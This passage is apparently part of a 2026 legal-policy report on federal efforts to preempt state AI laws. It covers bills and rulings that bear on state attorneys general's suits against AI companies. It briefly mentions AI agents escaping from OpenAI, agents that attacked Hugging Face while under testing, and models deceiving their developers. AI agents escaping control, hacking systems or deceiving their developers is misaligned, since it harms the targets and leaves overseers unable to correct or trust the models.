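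Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this case against each of the administration's moves. Four days after Trump signed the order, Butler wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

An order can still discourage states from passing laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the administration put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. But the overall effect seems to have been small. ABC News reported in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and that Illinois's bill had passed almost unanimously with Republican support.

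### xAI and Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave the federal government its first real chance to test its arguments. The act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. After a delay, it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

xAI sued Colorado in federal court in April. It argued mainly that the act would force it to change what Grok says, in violation of the First Amendment. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the act violated equal protection, because it counted disparate impact as discrimination but made an exception for efforts to increase diversity. The Mortgage Bankers Association later made a related argument against New Jersey's rules.

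No court ruled on either argument. Colorado held off enforcing the act, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports.

The administration got much of what it wanted without winning anything in court, but it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. Polis had signed the original act with reservations in 2024, the legislature had already postponed it once, and companies had lobbied against it from the start. Colorado is therefore weak evidence that a federal lawsuit can make a state retreat from a law its leaders firmly support.

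ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign that it would go to court against a state's AI law or withhold money. The claim about going to court overlooks Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a company's case instead of starting its own. The task force had existed since January, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do*.

### The FTC, Commerce and the FCC

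On 1 July, nearly four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the theory sketched in the order, a state law against biased AI may force a developer to alter accurate answers, which would deceive users who expect accuracy. Because federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, the developer could not obey both laws, and the federal one would prevail.

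The second step is doubtful. The FTC's example was a law like Colorado's AI Act, but that act required care in decisions about people and did not require developers to make their models produce false output. Colorado had also replaced the act seven weeks earlier. The third step fails if the developer tells users what it has changed. The FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of November, and even if adopted, it would only be the agency's opinion, which courts are free to reject.

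Commerce's list was due by 11 March 2026. If Commerce identified no laws, the FCC's deadline to begin its proceeding never started. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast counted three main attempts to override state AI laws: the order, the FTC proposal and a White House framework for legislation. It did not count a Commerce list or an FCC standard, which suggests that neither had achieved much.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

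Only Congress clearly has the power to block state AI laws as Trump wants, and it had considered doing so before he signed the order. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years. When that compromise collapsed, the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it from the bill.

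Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt failed too, and Trump signed his order a few weeks later.

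In its framework, published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It wanted a law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, released a 291-page draft of her own. It would combine preemption with a duty of care for AI developers and protections for children who use chatbots, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which helps explain her change of position.

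On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious bipartisan attempt to block state AI laws. For three years, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use those models.

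The draft would have replaced the frontier laws with similar federal duties. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized" and adds that state AGs could enforce the new federal standards. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's wording could preempt all three laws.

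The federal draft was not obviously weaker than the state laws. It allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counted each day separately, so a company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could have faced up to $30 million in penalties. Under SB 53, a court might treat the same failure as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The federal draft also did not make actual harm a condition for reporting an incident, so it might have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

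Both parties criticised the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state AI laws into a ceiling. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat undercut the proposal within a week. On the Republican side, the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

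Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The House referred the bill to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

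### The case for one national standard

Supporters of the federal effort say that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of rules for the same model. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin argues that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake the United States and do little for consumers. Trahan's office argues that the federal government can handle audits and transparency rules better than states. Federal agencies have classified information and technical staff that no state can match.

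The sponsors also think national rules would be safer. Houchin cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had just become public, as an incident that should not "stay behind closed doors". Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, said the bill would spare smaller companies red tape, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

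Another argument for national rules is that one state's laws can affect people who cannot vote for its legislature. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules can shape what people in Ohio use. At least for frontier models, this is a better argument than the complaint about cost.

The three frontier laws are so similar that a developer could meet most of their requirements with one framework and one reporting system. Reporting every incident within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline. The heaviest duties do not apply to small companies. The patchwork is a more serious problem for laws such as Colorado's original act, which covered many smaller firms, and for state rules about chatbots, training data and watermarks, which differ much more. Even in these areas, differing laws are easier to comply with than conflicting ones, and supporters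 of federal preemption have given few examples of conflicts.

### The attorneys general's objections

On 25 November 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a letter in which 36 AGs from both parties asked it to reject a moratorium. They argued that states had already passed laws against AI-generated sexual images, deception of voters and rent-setting by algorithm. Most of the 20 states with general privacy acts also let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions. The AGs said that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly to new dangers, and offered to work with Congress on federal rules.

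The attorneys general's best argument is that states act faster than Congress. California enacted its frontier law in September 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Congress still has not passed one. But the letter opposed a blanket ban, and the FRONTIER Act is much narrower, so the 36 AGs may not all oppose that bill too.

Only three of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had signed the letter (Arizona, Idaho and Kansas). The AGs of Florida, Kentucky and Texas, who have brought some of the most prominent technology cases, had not. An AG may have many reasons not to sign, and not signing does not mean supporting a moratorium. But these AGs have been suing under general laws, so they have less to lose if Congress overrides only AI-specific ones.

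### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

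Trahan has also changed her position on preemption. In July she praised the FRONTIER Act for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

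A floor is easy to apply to a deadline but harder to apply to a whole law. The June draft covered incidents that had caused no harm, which the state laws mostly do not, but it left out some cases of models deceiving their developers that the state laws cover. Neither is more protective in every respect, so a court might have to compare them one provision at a time. A floor would also leave developers with different rules in different states, which the bill's Republican sponsors wanted to end.

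The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors of any bill that has not passed by then would have to reintroduce it. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than most people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, or Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass.

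## Would federal preemption leave general laws in force?

If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on attorneys general will depend largely on how it treats generally applicable laws, which they use in most of their AI cases. Supporters of preemption often point out that their proposals exempt these laws, so states could still punish an AI company for fraud or discrimination. The exemption would probably protect suits over false advertising, but suits that ask a judge to change how a company trains or tests its models would be much more likely to be blocked.

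### Express, conflict and field preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it is displacing. Conflict preemption applies even without such a statement, when a company cannot obey both state and federal law or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC's theory that state rules against biased AI force companies to deceive their users is a conflict argument. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to regulate, as with nuclear power plant safety.

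The AI bills combine an express ban with a savings clause, which lists the state laws left in force. Such a clause makes field preemption unlikely, because Congress would hardly list surviving state laws in a field it meant to take over completely. It gives those laws less protection against conflict preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal car-safety law expressly preserved liability under common (judge-made) law, but the Supreme Court still rejected her claim 5–4. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and her suit would have taken that choice away.

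### What each proposal would save

The House's 2025 moratorium had the broadest wording. According to DLA Piper, it would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. That phrase is not limited to laws about AI, so a consumer-protection statute would have needed an exception. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) quotes the relevant exception, which spared requirements that a generally applicable law imposed "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions.

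Law firms read the moratorium differently. Baker McKenzie's *U.S. House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee Proposes Ban* said it appeared to exempt technology-neutral civil-rights and consumer-protection laws. Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement* warned that it could halt enforcement of laws on online safety, age verification and algorithms. Both could be right, because the test is easy to meet in some cases and hard in others. If Pieces had advertised the same error rate for software that used fixed templates instead of AI, Texas could have made the same accusation under the same statute. It is harder to name a non-AI system with functions comparable to Character.AI's. Kentucky might suggest a video game with scripted characters, and the company would answer that no such game holds an open-ended conversation.

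Discrimination cases might have fared even worse. The bill defined automated decision systems to include ordinary statistical scoring, so a lender's older credit formula could not have served as the comparison. Neither could a human loan officer, who is not a "system".

The moratorium also listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose, according to IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. That would have made it difficult for a state to argue that a lawsuit is not regulation. The House Rules Committee later added an exemption for any law that "carries a criminal penalty", according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. This would have protected a criminal investigation like Florida's. It might also have covered laws that its drafters did not intend to exempt, such as California's false-advertising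 statute, which makes a violation a misdemeanour although the AG normally enforces it through civil suits.

Under the White House framework of March 2026, states could still enforce general laws against AI developers and users, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes this preemption as "targeted" and the framework as nonbinding. The framework contains recommendations, not statutory language.

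However, the framework also recommends that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. A state can do either with a general law. Florida's suit, for example, blames OpenAI partly for what an accused gunman did after consulting ChatGPT. If Congress adopted all these recommendations without saying which prevails, a court would have to choose between them.

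Section 121 of the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, was much narrower. It would have displaced only laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", in the words quoted by The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A statute against deceptive selling does not specifically regulate the development of anything, so it would probably survive even without an exception. The draft added four exceptions anyway, which eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) sets out:

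- generally applicable laws
- common-law remedies
- powers that the act itself gives to states
- rules about offering or using a model once it has been deployed

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, includes civil rights, consumer privacy and copyright among its examples of general laws that would remain in force. The list omits consumer protection, but it is only illustrative.

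*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which reworked part of the June draft in July, covers fewer subjects but drops the word "specifically". It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It would preserve general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and laws protecting minors. States could also regulate the use of AI through consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers about how to train, evaluate or release a model. Unlike the June draft, the bill's section on state laws does not mention common-law remedies.

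In September, senators were drafting another bill that would override state AI laws, but they had not published its text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The argument that AGs could carry on

The optimistic argument for the AGs goes like this:

1. The federal measure displaces only AI-specific laws.
2. The statutes that AGs use are general laws.
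3. Applying a general law to an AI company does not make it an AI-specific law.
4. No other federal law displaces these statutes.

If these premises are all true, AGs can keep bringing the cases they bring now. But each premise is more likely to be true for some cases than for others.

### Would Congress displace only AI-specific laws?

Congress can easily write a law that displaces much more, as it did for airlines. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from enforcing laws "relating to rates, routes, or services" of airlines. In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted detailed guidelines on advertising fares. The association maintained that the guidelines created no new law and only explained how existing consumer statutes applied. Attorneys general have made much the same claim about their recent advisories on AI.

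In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for airlines that had gone to court after Texas threatened to sue them over fare advertisements. Texas argued that Congress had displaced only laws written specifically for airlines. The Court replied that the federal ban covered state laws "relating to" fares, a very broad phrase, and that a general law can relate to fares too. An older savings clause preserved existing remedies "at common law or by statute", but the Court held that this general provision did not override the specific ban. The federal Department of Transportation could still act against deceptive fare advertising. State AGs could not, but they could still act against deceptive advertising by almost every other kind of business.

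None of the published AI bills uses "relating to" in its main ban. The moratorium's "otherwise regulating" is somewhat narrower, but it would still have left AGs relying on the awkward test of comparable functions. Section 121 is close to the opposite of the airline law, because it displaces a state law only if that law specifically regulates development. The premise that general laws would stay in force is therefore sound for section 121 and mostly sound for the FRONTIER Act. Nobody can judge the Senate bill until its sponsors publish it, and changing a few words in a late negotiation could make a large difference.

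### Which laws are general?

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means. According to Bullock, the only certain point is that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. California's SB 53 would probably fail that test. The main consumer-protection statutes, civil-rights acts and nuisance laws should pass it easily, since many are older than the technology.

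Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians' voices, is much harder to classify. It forbids reproducing an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, so it covers a sound engineer using older tools as well as AI. But legislators clearly passed it because AI had made such copying easy. A judge would probably call the law general based on its text alone, but might not after considering its purpose.

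A law's text seems a better guide than the legislature's purpose to whether the law is general, because most new laws respond to some recent development and it is hard to know what a whole legislature had in mind. But a purely textual test is easy to evade. A state could take a law about chatbots, replace "chatbot" with "interactive service", and call the result general. The moratorium's test of comparable functions would have made this harder, because a judge would have had to ask whether the law really treated other services the same way.

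A law can also affect AI more than other technologies even if nobody wrote it with AI in mind. Texas, for example, passed its biometric law before modern AI, but nearly all companies that identify people from their faces now use machine learning to do it. Bullock thinks four specialists might give four different answers about such laws.

It is unclear whether several laws that AGs enforce count as general. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact apply to every employer and landlord, but some passages specifically address automated tools. A court might strike those passages and keep the general standard, which would be enough for most cases. There is a strong case that Nebraska's design code for children is general, because it covers online services in general. The case is weaker for Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, because that technology is now almost entirely AI.

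These distinctions matter much less under a narrow federal law. The ELVIS Act mainly covers the use of someone's voice, not model training, so section 121 would leave most of it in force whether or not it counts as a general law. Under the moratorium, the act's survival could have depended on that classification. Bullock's organisation, LawAI, found little guidance in precedent on the question, and Bullock expects courts to disagree.

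### Does using a general law against AI make it AI-specific?

In ordinary language, a general law does not become a law about AI when a state applies it to AI, just as a speed limit does not become a law about trucks when the police stop one. But courts also consider what duty a lawsuit would impose, and the precedents differ.

AGs can rely on *Altria Group v. Good* (2008). Smokers in Maine used the state's unfair-trade-practices act to sue Philip Morris over cigarettes advertised as "light", which they said were no better for them than ordinary ones. Federal law barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. The Supreme Court let the suit continue, 5–4, because the smokers were enforcing a general duty not to deceive, which was not based on smoking and health even though the alleged deception concerned both. The same reasoning would help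 Florida's claim that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, because the general duty not to deceive also covers statements about chatbots.

The decision is a slightly weaker precedent than it looks. The majority relied partly on a presumption that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Court declined to apply such a presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause. AGs would therefore need the wording of the preemption clause to support their position.

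AI companies can cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) to argue that federal preemption can displace general laws. Charles Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic for negligence after its balloon catheter burst in his artery during a heart procedure. Federal law bars states from imposing any "requirement" on a medical device that is different from, or in addition to, the federal requirements. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that common-law duties count as requirements, even when they apply to all products, because a jury that awards damages for a bad design is in effect requiring a better one. States could still provide a remedy for breaking a duty that matched a federal one.

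*Riegel* would be a poor guide to section 121. The Food and Drug Administration had examined and approved the catheter in that case, whereas the June draft would not have required an agency to approve each model. The draft also displaced a "law or regulation" rather than a "requirement", the term at issue in *Riegel*. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that "a law or regulation" in a boat-safety statute did not include common-law claims. The FRONTIER Act uses "requirement", so a company could cite *Riegel* if a state tried to use negligence or nuisance law to impose new duties on audits or incident reports.

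### Is a court order a regulation of development?

Florida wants independent guardrails on OpenAI's new models, some of the eight states that sued in October want limits on self-improving models, and California wants changes to testing. A legislature that passed any of these demands as an AI statute would plainly be regulating development. It would be odd if a judge could impose the same demand under a consumer-protection law when the legislature could not enact it.

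The states can reasonably answer that an injunction is a remedy against one company that has broken the law or probably has, while a statute also binds companies that have done nothing wrong. Section 121 preserves general laws, and the sponsors' summaries mention no limit on the remedies under those laws. On the wording alone, a state should be able to ask for an injunction.

OpenAI could then argue that the order conflicts with Congress's purpose. The draft's stated purpose is to let the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks", according to DLA Piper. A state judge who set testing rules for one of the largest developers would be doing much the same thing. As in *Geier*, the Court might find a conflict despite a savings clause. An order to stop making false statements about testing would probably survive, but an order that prescribed the tests could well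 be preempted.

California's suit is the most vulnerable to preemption. The draft defines development as acts that a developer performs or directs before a model's deployment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that were being tested. So California probably could not use the exception for deployed models and would have to rely on the exceptions for general laws and common-law remedies. Florida could also use the exception for deployed models for its advertising claim.

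The line between development and deployment is hard to draw, even for a released product. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the question, and *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the distinction "breaks down under scrutiny". ARI says that only a developer can fix a biased or dangerous model, by training it differently. If a court ordered Character.AI to stop its characters from encouraging self-harm, the company might have to retrain its model, which looks like development.

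This argument is good for AI-specific laws on chatbots but weaker for the cases AGs bring now, because section 121 preserves general laws separately from laws on deployment. ARI also exaggerates when it says all core safety work happens during development. A company can check users' ages, filter a model's answers or end a dangerous conversation without retraining the model. An AG worried about preemption has good reason to ask for those measures first.

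The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring developers to obtain outside certification as a condition of developing or releasing a model, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risks. This might block Florida's demand for independent guardrails, depending on what the guardrails are. Although a complete ban on developing self-improving models would be far more intrusive, the bill's section on state laws would not expressly block it, because such a ban doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

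The bill is also unclear about whether "order" includes court orders. The word may mean only orders that governors and agencies adopt, but a state can "enforce" a court's order too. The exception for general laws does not settle the question. It covers orders that do not "target" AI developers, and an injunction against OpenAI targets one. The state would argue that the law behind the injunction is general and that the bill preserves its power to enforce that law.

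### Could other federal provisions displace these statutes?

A savings clause may protect state laws only from the section of the act that contains it. Both House texts would also give licensed auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by a model they had assessed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists this immunity under the rules on audits, not in the section on state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, the only exception would be a federal claim for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so auditors would no longer be liable for those losses under ordinary negligence law. The direct effect on AGs would probably be small, because the immunity would not cover AI developers and an AG could argue that a civil penalty is not a claim for loss.

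Federal law can also let an AG sue while taking away the power to investigate first. In 2005 New York's AG, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending records because public data suggested that Black and Hispanic borrowers were paying more for mortgages. Federal law restricts who may exercise "visitorial powers" (supervision and inspection) over national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), named after Spitzer's successor, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that New York could sue national banks to enforce state lending law that federal law had not displaced. It also held that the AG could not subpoena their records on his own authority before suing.

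A similar rule for AI companies would greatly weaken state enforcement. It would have blocked the subpoena that New York served on OpenAI for the 42-member coalition and California's subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. AGs would have to sue using news reports and chat logs before they could request the company's documents. Florida and the eight states have shown that this is possible for chatbots, but it would be far harder for a biased lending model or an unreleased AI agent.

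Neither House text appears to contain such a rule. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' safety reports. They could also sue under the act, although a federal suit over the same violations would put state suits on hold. Existing federal limits, such as Section 230 and the First Amendment, would apply regardless of what Congress wrote about general laws.

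### Five claims under narrow and broad wording

The table below is analysis, since no court has applied either wording to these claims. The narrow wording comes from section 121. The broad wording is a hypothetical ban on state laws "relating to" AI models, a phrase copied from the airline law, with no exception for general laws. Even that phrase has limits, because the Court accepted in *Morales* that some state laws affect fares too remotely to be preempted. The table covers only preemption, and a claim that survives could still fail for other reasons.

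| AG's claim | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety (Florida) | Survives | Probably blocked, like the states' claims over airline advertising |
| Character.AI's design exploits children (Kentucky) | Survives, but the company could challenge an order to retrain its model | Blocked |
| A lender's model unjustifiably harms Black and Hispanic applicants (Massachusetts) | Survives, because the claim concerns how the lender uses the model | Probably blocked |
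| OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance (California) | Probably survives, but an order setting testing rules might not | Blocked |
| Character.AI should not transfer users' private chats to a buyer (42 AGs) | Survives | May survive for the chats themselves, but probably not for models trained on them |

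## Other federal limits on state lawsuits

Even if Congress never passes an AI statute, AI companies can raise several federal defences against AGs. The two most important are Section 230, the federal law on liability for online content, and the First Amendment. OpenAI will probably raise both against each of the eight states that sued it in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), those suits share counsel and contain long identical passages. But eight different state judges will hear them and may rule differently.

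### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames somebody on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The law overrides inconsistent state law, so it binds AGs as well as private plaintiffs. Its exception for criminal cases covers only federal crimes, so OpenAI could also invoke Section 230 if Florida prosecuted the company.

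A service loses Section 230 protection for content it helped to create or develop, even in part. With a chatbot, the company's own model produces the words. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, says it does not protect chatbot companies. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 against a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, and took this as a sign that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots.

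Companies can argue that a model only "remixes" what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* says this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. Pennsylvania could probably prove this about the invalid licence number that a Character.AI "psychiatrist" gave its investigator. The companies' argument is stronger when a chatbot accurately repeats something dangerous from a website, such as facts about weapons, though even then the sentences are usually new.

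The closest rulings concern scam advertisements on Facebook for Chinese penny stocks. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in San Francisco, decided two cases brought by victims of the scams. He refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text from the scammers' instructions. He dismissed *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements.

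Goldman (2026) suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material that a model generates. That reading would help AGs a good deal, because a chatbot user's prompt is much like the scammers' instructions. But the ruling is one trial judge's view of allegations that he had to assume were true, and he dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims.

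Supporters of wider Section 230 protection have less to cite. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* points to a 2024 decision that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In that case, X was making decisions about its users' words rather than supplying its own.

AGs can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. A Kentucky judge rejected TikTok's Section 230 defence in a suit over features such as infinite scrolling, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*. The Kentucky AG brought that suit under the same statute he is using against Character.AI. A California judge also tentatively rejected TikTok's Section 230 defence in February, as Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports.

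A company that loses on Section 230 in federal court may have to go to trial before it can appeal. On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings denying it immunity in the states' child-safety case (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen). The trial began eight days later.

For now, Section 230 is most useful against claims about material that users wrote or posted. It could protect Character.AI from liability for a profile that a user wrote, or X from liability for hosting a sexualised image that a user posted, but it probably doesn't protect xAI from liability for making the image. Snap could make the unusual argument that another company supplied its chatbot's words, because My AI runs on OpenAI's technology. Utah could answer that Snap helped to develop those words, because it told the US Senate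 that it had programmed My AI to follow the company's own guidelines.

If higher courts extended Section 230 to a model's output, the law could defeat much of Kentucky's case against Character.AI and large parts of the suits against OpenAI. It would barely affect claims about OpenAI's own advertising, its agents' hacking or a lender's scoring model, because those claims are not based on what someone else said.

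### False advertising and free speech

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Central Hudson* (1980). Texas could therefore challenge the error rate that Pieces advertised without raising a serious free-speech problem. If OpenAI's page for parents misled them about its parental controls, the company would have no free-speech defence either.

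Deciding which of a company's statements count as advertising can be difficult. In the 1990s Nike answered reports of poor conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters. A Californian sued, alleging that some of the answers were false, and Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate. California's supreme court ruled 4–3 in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled.

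Sam Altman's interviews and OpenAI's essays about AI risk raise the same problem. They may reassure customers, but they are also part of a political argument about how to govern AI. A case based on a product page is therefore safer for an AG than one based on a chief executive's remarks about the future of humanity. This weakens the states' case where it relies on broad statements such as "core to our mission", which OpenAI can already attack as puffery.

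### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, because its users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case in May 2025. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025) reported, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights.

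Conway objected that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law-review article. She left the company free to explain it later, so people go too far when they describe her decision, as they sometimes do, as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. The company never had to explain, because the case settled in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed her decision.

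Garcia had argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human's intention to communicate. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* explains that she cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which a federal appeals court said that a cat has no free-speech rights. The comparison has a weakness, because Character.AI was asserting the rights of its human users, and people can have a right to receive information even if its source has no rights.

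Critics of Conway's decision worry about what governments could do without this protection. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. That risk is a good reason to protect chatbot output from political censorship, but a weaker reason to protect a company that lets a chatbot have sexual conversations with a child.

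Other courts have mostly avoided the issue:

- In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in May 2025, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's false claim that a radio host had embezzled money. OpenAI won.
- In July 2026 a Delaware judge put off the novel questions in a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal (2026).
- In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict which posts will interest a user are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

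The last of these rulings helps AGs somewhat, but a feed only selects posts. A chatbot produces sentences, which look much more like speech.

A private case over the Florida State University shooting could produce a clearer answer. In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by the widow of a man killed in the attack, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

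Even if chatbot output is speech, states can regulate some of it. They may punish words that form part of a crime and keep sexual material from children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. But in 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Kentucky therefore has a stronger case against Character.AI's sexual chats with children than against violent stories.

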